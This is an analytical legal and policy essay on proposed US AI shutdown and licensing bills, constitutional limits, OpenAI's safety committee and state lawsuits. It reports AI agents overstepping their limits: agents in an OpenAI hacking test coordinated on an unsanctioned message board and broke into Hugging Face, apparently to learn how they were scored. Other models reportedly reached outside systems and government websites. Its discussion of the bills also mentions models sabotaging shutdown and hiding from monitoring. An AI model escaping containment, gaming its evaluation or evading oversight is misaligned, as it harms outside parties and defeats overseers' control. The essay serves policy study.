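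The sponsors want to regulate a few companies, and letting the computing threshold only rise stops a later official from gradually extending the law to universities and start-ups. But the heaviest duties already apply only to companies with billions of dollars in revenue and spending. The threshold mainly determines who must publish a report on each new model and who can receive an emergency order. A test of what the model can do would suit those purposes better, perhaps with computing as a first filter. Executive Order 14409 uses a classified test of this kind.

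### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the emergency power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the system down. The FRONTIER Act has no such requirement, although an order to switch off a model only works if someone can carry it out.

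The Secretary could issue an order after determining, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident has occurred". A covered incident is sabotage of a shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage, concealment by a model of its abilities or actions from monitoring, or a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. The damage thresholds are far lower than those in the FRONTIER Act, and some incidents qualify without causing any damage.

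But the Secretary could not order a shutdown until an incident occurred. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bill, said that the government could act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill mentions a credible risk only as something to consider in rules about the technical ability to intervene.

For the same reason, the bill would not have authorized the June order. Commerce feared that people would misuse Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and nobody had reported that either model had sabotaged a shutdown, hidden from its monitors or caused $100 million in damage. Lieu's office nevertheless wrote that the bill "addresses the problems" that the two models caused.

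After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and a failure to answer would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order, apparently without asking for reconsideration first. Asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order, and the bill provides no automatic stay during the court case.

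A developer could therefore reach a judge about 40 days sooner than under the FRONTIER Act, but would know much less about what to challenge. The Kill Switch Act does not entitle the company to written reasons, a hearing or access to the evidence. It requires action to be "proportionate" to the incident but sets no expiry date. The court does not have to hurry, though it could grant a stay under its usual rules.

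A company that defied an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Other violations could bring penalties of up to $2 million a day.

The bill covers companies that offer a model as a hosted service and earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year. This excludes companies that only publish weights. The model must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing, at market prices, to develop. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations, close to the FRONTIER Act's threshold. If the price halved, the number of operations needed to reach $100 million would automatically double. But the Secretary must review the definition every year and may broaden or narrow it.

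### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities. OpenAI had believed the agents were isolated. In August, METR, an independent evaluation group, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test.

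Lieu's office cited the break-in as a reason for the Kill Switch Act. Yet the bill counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking part in a test. The text is dated July 13, ten days before the bill was introduced, so the drafters may have written the exclusion before they knew of the attack.

The exclusion is sensible because developers deliberately provoke models into sabotage and deception to find weaknesses, and a law that treated each success as an incident would punish careful testing. The difficulty arises when a test has effects outside the test environment.

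Homeland Security would argue that the test did not extend beyond OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face was not part of the test, and nobody had agreed to let the agents attack it. The bill also defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", which does not describe a real company's servers.

OpenAI could answer that the bill also excludes "other structured testing" without defining it. A controlled environment is one of the features that distinguish red-teaming from structured testing in general, so other structured testing presumably doesn't need one. The agents were also still pursuing a goal connected with the test when they broke in.

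Homeland Security has the better argument, because on OpenAI's reading a company could avoid the law by calling any dangerous activity a test. But the department would be relying on a contested reading in an emergency. It could not settle the question in advance, because the bill lets the Secretary update the definitions of covered companies and technology but not the definition of an incident. Congress could fix this by limiting the exclusion to conduct that stays inside the test environment.

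The gap matters because other known escapes also happened during tests. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in which a Claude model reached outside systems during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup also reports that OpenAI's models had broken into or probed outside systems, including US and Australian government websites.

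The FRONTIER Act has no general exclusion for testing and covers models that a company uses only internally. If the model was above the computing threshold, OpenAI would have had to report the loss of control to Commerce within 72 hours. An emergency order would have been harder to justify because breaking into one website does well under $1 billion in damage. The Secretary would have had to show a material risk that the same agents would do something much worse. After the break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, sought to add language to the bill on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

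### The two bills compared

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, through the cybersecurity agency's director |
| Finding | Imminent catastrophic risk | A covered incident has occurred |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | More than $100 million of computing, from a company with at least $500 million in related revenue |
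| Possible orders | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Proportionate action, up to shutdown |
| Notice beforehand | Yes, unless the danger is too close | Not required |
| Duration | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | No limit |
| Review by the department | Hearing, with a decision within 30 days of the request | Reconsideration, requested within 48 hours and decided within five days |
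| Court | District court in Washington, after a final order | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the order |
| Automatic stay | No | No |
| Maximum civil penalty for defying an order | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |
| Criminal penalty | Up to ten years in prison | None |

If Congress passed both bills as written, they could conflict. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause would block a Homeland Security order based on an imminent catastrophic risk, because the Kill Switch Act does not refer to section 8. Homeland Security would have to justify its order as a response to a past incident rather than to the danger of a worse one, even though that danger would usually be the reason for a shutdown.

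In September, the FRONTIER Act was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. In the Senate that week, Republican John Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to advance a separate shutdown bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. Other senators blocked it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

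Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee, then said he favored a kill switch for models that "go rogue", according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*. They also reported that some Democrats feared Republicans would push through an AI bill of their choosing, possibly the FRONTIER Act, between the November election and the new Congress.

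Democrats won both chambers in that election, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Bills that have not passed when the new Congress begins in January expire, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Lieu and Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's leading Democratic sponsor, would then be in the majority, and Obernolte would be in the minority.

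## Bills that require approval before release, and their constitutional limits

Under the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, a developer could still release a model without approval, but officials could stop it afterwards. Two other bills would involve the government before release. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require tests but give no official an express power to refuse a release. A year later, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would require approval and ban some models outright.

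### The Hawley-Blumenthal tests

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Nobody could deploy such a system without joining a testing program at the Department of Energy and giving the Energy Secretary, on request, the material needed to run the tests, which can include code, training data and weights. Deploying a system means giving outsiders access to it, including by publishing the weights, so a company could still use an untested model internally.

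The department would have 90 days to set up the program. Its testers would try to jailbreak each model with techniques at least as strong as those they expect attackers to use, and estimate the likelihood of an "adverse AI incident". Such incidents include loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure and deception of the model's operators. They also include a "significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets, which would be hard to measure in a laboratory.

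The developer gets a formal report on the risks, but the bill doesn't set a safety standard that the model must meet. If the tests showed that a model could help a novice make a nerve agent, the developer could apparently release it the next day without breaking this law.

A Secretary could still deliberately delay a release, because the bill sets no deadline for finishing the tests and no limit on requests for material. If the department asks for the full training data a week before a launch, and then for details of the model's architecture, the developer cannot lawfully launch until it has answered. The bill also doesn't say whether a developer "participates" in the program once it enrolls or only once testing is over. If participation begins only once testing is over, the department could hold a model back indefinitely without finding anything wrong with it.

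A developer that deploys without complying faces a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. The bill has no appeal clause, so the Administrative Procedure Act would apply. A written decision that a developer was out of compliance would probably be final enough to challenge. If the department kept testing instead, the developer would have to argue that the department had delayed unreasonably, which is difficult when the bill sets no deadline. The developer could also deploy the model and contest the fine afterwards. If it deployed the model for 90 days and lost, it would owe at least $90 million, which only a large company could risk.

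The sponsors wanted the program to produce evidence for a later law. Within 360 days, the Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, including licensing requirements. The program would develop options as drastic as nationalization, and it would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The Secretary could propose a different definition of the systems covered, but Congress would have to approve it by a joint resolution enacted into law. If more efficient training let dangerous models fall below the threshold, correcting the definition would probably be slow.

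The legislation database AGORA listed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* as proposed but not enacted, in an entry based on a February 2026 copy. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, included a similar Energy Department program in a broader AI bill. The Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank, objected that such a scheme would hurt start-ups, though established developers might cope.

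### The Sanders-Casar ban and its new department

Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as either a system that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity". The bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy either kind.

It would also ban systems with any "precursor" trait, one that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six such traits and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one, including inside a company. One trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another concerns hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban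 proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

The best models on sale probably have several of these traits. The sponsors said in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so Reason concluded that the bill would outlaw AI that frontier laboratories are developing now. Casar replied to a broader version of this worry by saying that the bill would not pause all AI systems, which is true but doesn't help developers of frontier models.

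According to the sponsors' summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a developer might be able to train one out of a model and keep the rest. This seems feasible for some kinds of weapons knowledge. It would be much harder for AI research skills, because a model that writes good software can also write the software that AI researchers need.

Because the ban covers possession, it would also apply to users. An American university that had downloaded a Chinese open-weight model with one listed trait would be holding an illegal file. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

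Advanced systems outside the ban would face a pause and then an approval process. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that these rules cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of the Hawley-Blumenthal threshold. The pause would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call.

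The department would write the rules on what a developer has to prove, with scientific advice from a board of experts. The sponsors' summary sets no date for ending the pause. White House review and public comment alone could take 210 to 240 days for a significant rule, based on the periods Mark and Scher give. The president would also have to nominate a secretary and have the Senate confirm them. A president who wanted a longer pause could leave posts empty, while one who disliked the pause could quickly fill them with people who would write lenient rules.

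The summary also mentions no appeal from a refusal. The developer could sue under the default rules, but even a judge who thought the department was wrong would struggle to give quick relief. A judge can suspend an order to take a model offline, which allows the model to return. But when the law forbids release without approval, suspending a refusal doesn't give the developer that approval. The judge would have to order the department to grant it, which courts rarely do, or send the application back for another decision.

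Some employees of the companies the bill would restrict supported it. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes endorsements from an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer, who thought the current path would most likely end in an "existential catastrophe". The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that also worries about superintelligence, asked for a more measured approach.

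The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposed the proposed ban because it would be permanent and unilateral, although he thought a temporary pause lasting years might be necessary. ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank, objected mainly that a ban would prevent medical, scientific and economic progress. This objection is strong against a permanent ban but weaker against an approval requirement, which would delay those benefits without giving them up.

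In November, Casar said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. Such a ban would have to cover what companies do internally, since a company could run such a system for months without releasing anything. Even with their new majorities, Democrats will be up to 31 House seats and 11 Senate seats short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

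### Three positions on a power to block

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a power that went beyond compulsory testing but stopped short of a ban. In a passage that Rozenshtein quotes, he argued that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model found, "in light of third-party assessment, to present unacceptable risks". The assessor would supply the technical evidence, so an official who wanted to punish a company could not simply assert that its model was dangerous.

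The best reply is that an assessor can estimate a risk but cannot decide whether it is acceptable. An official could allow one company's model and block another's with the same test results. A law could narrow that discretion by setting acceptable results in advance and requiring the official to explain any departure publicly. Rozenshtein likewise wanted Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process.

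The Center for American Progress would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to courts and possibly a congressional override. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. But it worries that a president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested, or secretly demand changes to what a model says as a condition of release. It therefore wants the safeguards to apply "regardless of the authority used", which would close the gap the FRONTIER Act leaves for export controls.

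The override is the weak part of this plan. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress has been able to reverse an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. A president whose own officials had stopped a model would probably veto a law reversing them. Congress could avoid this problem by making every restriction expire after, say, 60 days unless both houses voted to extend it. But then a dangerous model would return to the market whenever Congress was too divided or too slow to vote. Disclosure is also risky because a full account of a jailbreak would teach attackers how to use it, though officials could publish their reasons without the details needed to reproduce it.

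Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, gives the Cato Institute's case against pre-release vetting. He expects any agency with that power to come under the industry's influence and to punish companies its political masters dislike. He thinks the risk of retaliation is particularly high for a product that people use to create expressive content. He supports his case partly by analogy with drug regulators, who he says have ordered additional reviews for political reasons.

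But the government acted against Anthropic when no licensing law existed. Londoño largely concedes this point. He writes that under a system set up by Congress, the government would have to give public reasons and allow appeals, and he considers the present informal arrangement worse than formal licensing. A defender of licensing could add that a developer who alone decides whether its model is safe has a stronger interest in approving it than any captured official would.

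Cato still has a good point that licensing would give officials more frequent chances to pressure companies. An export-control letter is exceptional and attracts attention. Under a licensing law, officials would handle every major release and could punish a company by asking for one more test each time. A deadline for decisions would protect against this better than a right to appeal, because officials would not have issued a refusal that the company could appeal.

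### Why the statute has to be explicit

Any of these plans needs a law from Congress that clearly grants the power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a leading case on the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court refused to let the Environmental Protection Agency rely on a rarely used clause of the Clean Air Act to shift electricity generation away from coal. The agency's reading of the clause was arguably possible, but the Court required clear authorization from Congress for a decision of that size.

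An Energy Secretary would have the same difficulty with the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. If the Secretary announced that a developer "participates" in the program only when its model passes the tests, that reading would turn a testing law into a licensing law for a whole industry. Under *Loper Bright*, a judge would interpret the word without deferring to the department. The judge would also notice that the bill asks the Secretary to recommend licensing to Congress, which suggests that Congress has not already granted the power to license.

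The Sanders-Casar bill should survive this kind of challenge because it explicitly requires final approval. Disputes over its terms are more likely. Judges would decide for themselves whether a trait "could lead to" superintelligence, and their answers would determine which models the department could approve. *Loper Bright* allows Congress to expressly delegate some judgments to an agency, so the bill could direct the department to define each trait by rule, within stated limits. A court would then mainly check whether the department had stayed within those limits and explained its reasoning.

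Congress could shorten the rulemaking by writing the first standards into the statute and letting the agency adjust them, but members would have to agree on technical details that they usually leave to others.

### Whether a model licence is a prior restraint

A prior restraint forbids speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards, and American courts are very suspicious of it. A licence requirement for models raises the issue only if releasing a model is a form of speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. It probably also protects text that people use a model to write, though the right would belong to the person, not the model.

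The best-known case dates from the 1990s, when the government required the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing an encryption program called Snuffle. A federal judge held that his source code was speech. An appeals court agreed in 1999 but later withdrew its opinion, so that opinion is not binding. Other judges have since considered how far software communicates ideas rather than simply performing a function. On that approach, a file of weights that people cannot read has a weak claim to protection as speech. A hosted model has a somewhat stronger claim, because blocking it also stops customers from using it to write.

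If the First Amendment does apply, the legal test depends largely on the kind of restraint. Mark and Scher regard a scheme to classify AI research as a classic prior restraint, which the government could defend only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They expect courts to treat approval of models as an administrative restraint, which is lawful if the licensing procedure has enough safeguards.

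The Supreme Court described those safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). A Baltimore cinema owner had shown a film without submitting it to the state's censors, who admitted they would have licensed it. The Court struck down Maryland's censorship law. It held that a censor must either grant a licence or go to court within a short fixed period. The court must then decide promptly, and the censor has to prove that the film is not protected speech.

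The Court set deadlines for acting "promptly" in *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), a case about obscene imports. It gave the government 14 days to go to court and the trial court 60 days to decide, or 74 days in all. Both courts that ruled on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic took more than twice as long.

Neither bill seems designed for such a test. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets no deadline for testing and would leave the developer to go to court. Congress could fix much of this by letting the developer release the model if the department had not finished testing within a set period. The Sanders-Casar bill conflicts with *Freedman* more fundamentally. Approval before release is supposed to keep a model off the market when the evidence is inconclusive, but the developer would win in those cases if the department had to sue within weeks and prove the danger.

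The government would answer that it was licensing software's capabilities rather than speech. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that a permit system for large events in parks did not need the *Freedman* procedures because officials did not judge the content of speech, but it still required standards clear enough for a court to review. In an earlier case about licences for adult businesses, a plurality of justices kept two of the *Freedman* requirements, a prompt decision and access to a prompt court ruling, but let the city leave it to the business to sue.

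This argument is strongest for hacking, where a model can break into a computer without telling anyone anything. It is weaker for biological weapons, because the danger comes largely from information that the model gives a reader. It would fail completely if officials made different political answers a condition of approval, which the Center for American Progress fears they might. Congress would be wise to include deadlines and fast court review in any licensing law, since it can't know which argument a court will accept. Shifting the burden of proof to the government is a harder choice, because it would remove much of the protection that licensing is meant to give the public.

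### Due process before a costly halt

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take liberty or property without due process of law. Mark and Scher consider this a minor obstacle to approval regulation, but they advise lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and when. If a law says the department "may" approve a model, an applicant probably has no property right in an approval. If it says the department "shall" approve any model that meets the published standards, an applicant whose model meets them has a much stronger claim to a fair hearing.

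A developer whose model is already on sale has more to lose. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how much further procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest. Halting a hosted model could cost its developer a lot of money, and the technical evidence may be open to dispute. Showing the developer that evidence and giving it two days to reply would place little burden on officials unless the danger was immediate.

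In urgent cases, officials can act before holding a hearing, but they must then hold one and decide promptly. *Barry v. Barchi* (1979) concerned a harness-racing trainer whose licence New York suspended for 15 days after a drug test on his horse. The Court allowed the suspension without a prior hearing because the state had good grounds for suspicion. But it found the law unconstitutional as applied because the law did not guarantee a prompt hearing and decision afterwards, so the trainer could have served the whole suspension before anyone ruled on it. A developer whose release officials had halted for several weeks would make the same complaint.

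The two courts that reviewed the Pentagon's designations disagreed on whether Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first, though they applied different statutes.

If Congress paused every system above a threshold, it would not have to give each developer a hearing first. The Supreme Court has held since 1915 that people affected by a general law have no right to individual hearings before it takes effect. A developer could still demand a hearing on a fact specific to its case, such as whether its model took 10^25 operations to train.

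Due process also requires criminal laws to be clear enough for people to obey. According to Reason, METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI used in research. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, an engineer could go to prison over whether that doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, which is a matter of opinion. A court might well strike down that phrase or read it narrowly. It would be less likely to object to a rule with a measurable test, such as a score on a named benchmark.

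### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

These procedures are less useful if the person running them fears dismissal for a decision the president dislikes. After *Slaughter*, Congress almost certainly can't stop the president from dismissing members of a model-licensing commission at will. Neither approval bill tries to. The Energy Secretary would run one system and the head of a new cabinet department would run the other, and presidents have always been able to dismiss cabinet secretaries.

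Congress could still require votes from both parties on such a commission, but the president could fire the minority members and leave their seats empty. If the law required approval before release, the commission could then approve no models, and new releases would stop. If the commission could only issue emergency orders, the firings would leave it unable to halt any release. Congress would have to specify in advance what happens to pending applications when the commission lacks a quorum.

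A board that only gives advice may be easier to protect from removal by the president, because the reasoning in *Slaughter* concerns people who exercise executive power. The Sanders-Casar bill already includes an advisory board. If the law also made the department publish the board's advice and explain any disagreement, a judge reviewing a refusal could compare the advice with the explanation. The president would still control the decision, but it would be harder to disguise a political reason as a technical one.

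If Congress gave private assessors the final decision on releases, the law would be much harder to defend as constitutional than the subsidy program the Supreme Court upheld in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A private company helps run that program, but the Federal Communications Commission keeps control of the decisions, which was part of the Court's reason for upholding it.

Federal judges are the most independent officials available, since they serve for life and the president cannot remove them. A law could require the department to get a court order before blocking a model, much as *Freedman* required of film censors. This would be too slow in emergencies unless officials could first halt the release for a few days. It would also not stop a captured department from approving a dangerous model, because the department would have no reason to go to court.

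## State attorneys general and OpenAI: a committee that can halt releases, and lawsuits

OpenAI started as a nonprofit. In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object to its plan to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. In return, OpenAI agreed to keep a committee that can halt the release of a model. By the end of 2026, California had sued OpenAI over its testing, and Florida had asked a judge to restrict the company's development of new models.

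### The Safety and Security Committee

The attorneys general had this influence under charity law and did not need a law about AI. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state.

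The Safety and Security Committee is part of the nonprofit's board, not the company's. OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025) confirms that the committee can order the company to reduce a model's risks, and can stop the release if it considers this necessary. It can do both even when the model's risks are within OpenAI's own thresholds.

The committee therefore doesn't have to make any particular finding. If its members distrust a test result, they can hold the model back without proving it is dangerous. They could also allow a release with a smaller fix, such as a stronger filter. The agreements set no deadline for a decision and don't require the committee to publish its reasons.

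The memorandum also calls for a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which actions it covers. If the contract covers only releases, the committee could not have used the approval right to stop the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026. The committee's general authority extends to model development, so the contract could plausibly cover more than releases.

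Neither agreement specifies who appoints the committee's members. Under Delaware corporate law, a board normally appoints its own committees, so the nonprofit's directors presumably choose the members. The memorandum names Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as the first chair and bars the chair from serving on the company's board.

As of September 2026, every director except Kolter served on both boards, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by advocacy groups that opposed the restructuring. OpenAI had until late October to name another director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. The two directors it added in July joined both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

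To address this conflict, the agreements require directors, on safety and security issues, to consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. A director who wants to delay a profitable model therefore has a good legal defence. The rule does much less to restrain a director who wants to release the model, because that director can argue that the release would benefit humanity.

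### What the attorneys general can enforce

OpenAI must notify California's attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority. It must also give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to certain major changes, such as a change in the company's control or mission. Senior company officials must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The San Francisco Superior Court hears disputes over the memorandum, which neither side can end alone.

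If OpenAI took away the committee's power to halt releases, the attorney general could ask the court to enforce the agreement. But the agreement doesn't let him halt a release himself or order the committee to do so. If the committee approved a dangerous model, he could try suing the directors for neglecting their duties to the charity. Courts rarely second-guess a decision that directors made honestly and with adequate information, so he would probably need evidence that they had ignored the danger or put profits first.

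Neither agreement provides an appeal from the committee's decisions. OpenAI's executives could ask the committee to reconsider or take their case to the nonprofit's board, which presumably can replace the committee's members. Shareholders would find it hard to sue over lost profits because the directors had to ignore profits. Members of the public are not parties to the memorandum, so their best option is to persuade an attorney general to act.

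### Two delays, and Anthropic's trust

The committee has delayed releases, but there is no public evidence that it has permanently stopped one. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay". He said its requests for more information had also delayed other models, and that the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain welcomed the testimony but noted that the public doesn't know when or why the committee used these powers.

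When the restructuring was approved, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). He said there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The two delays are some evidence that it has, but it is hard to say how much without knowing how long they lasted or what they cost OpenAI.

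The stronger criticism now is that the committee may lack the resources to find problems. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Without its own testers, the committee relies largely on information from the company it oversees.

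Anthropic has no committee with comparable power. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of its board. They could appoint more cautious directors, but they can't block a model's release themselves. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's terms without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of new models, leaves release decisions to the company. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. The Trust is not publicly known to have stopped a release. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the general public that spring, but presented this as the company's own decision.

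### Florida's request to restrict new models

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026. The suit mostly concerned ChatGPT's effects on its users, especially minors. According to PPC Land (2026), Florida brought ten counts, including unfair and deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state asked for an injunction, damages, OpenAI's profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

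On September 28, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, which would apply before a trial. It would bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing AI models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reported that he cited incidents in which OpenAI's systems had escaped their constraints, hacked outside servers and entered government websites.

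A Florida court normally grants a temporary injunction only if the state is substantially likely to win, irreparable harm is likely without the order, money would not be an adequate remedy, and the order would serve the public interest. Florida courts often presume irreparable harm when the state enforces a law that expressly authorizes injunctions, as its deceptive-practices law does. The court's decision would then depend largely on whether Uthmeier could show a probable violation.

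The request about minors is easier to connect to the original suit, which was about harm to ChatGPT's users. The request about new models is harder to connect, because Florida sued seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Uthmeier could argue that OpenAI deceived Floridians when it called its products safe, and that the later incidents prove it. But a judge could stop any deception by ordering OpenAI to correct its statements, without restricting the models it develops.

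A nuisance claim fits the request better because it targets dangerous conduct rather than misleading statements. But a judge in Highlands County would still have to decide whether to restrict research that takes place mostly in California and affects customers everywhere. OpenAI could switch off ChatGPT for minors in Florida without changing its service in other states, but it couldn't develop a new model with third-party guardrails for Florida alone.

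If the judge granted the request in full, the order would also have to specify who counts as an independent third party and how strong the guardrails must be. The FRONTIER Act would leave similar questions to a federal office with technical staff. A state judge could appoint an expert, but if the order were still vague, OpenAI would risk contempt of court by misinterpreting it. OpenAI could appeal an injunction immediately and ask for a stay.

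Florida has won only a procedural ruling so far. OpenAI had moved the case to federal court, but in September a judge sent it back, holding that the federal court had no jurisdiction over the state's consumer-protection claims (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). The judge also rejected "complete preemption", the rare situation in which federal law covers an area so fully that a state claim becomes a federal one. OpenAI can still argue in state court that a federal law overrides a particular claim. Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists the injunction request as under deliberation, and no ruling had been reported by early December.

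### California's suit over testing

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI nonprofit and its company in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. The same court would hear a dispute over the 2025 memorandum, but Bonta's claims are based on two general laws. The first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second alleges a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that a whole community shares.

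The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, and misled the public by promising strict controls and constant monitoring. Attorney General Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

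An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out for a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI also pointed to the safeguards it had strengthened and the technical reports it had published since July. Other companies' incidents may help OpenAI argue that the risk is common in the industry, but they do little to rebut the claim that its own public statements were false.

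Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and abate the nuisance, meaning remove or reduce the danger. He also seeks OpenAI's profits from the violations, repayment of improperly obtained money, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Counting each misleading statement, or each customer who relied on one, could make the total far larger.

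The orders therefore matter more than the fines. The suit is mainly about how OpenAI trains and tests models, and the complaint acknowledges that the company puts safeguards in the models it releases. An order to isolate or monitor tests would leave existing products online, but it could delay the next model if OpenAI had to build a secure environment before it could finish testing.

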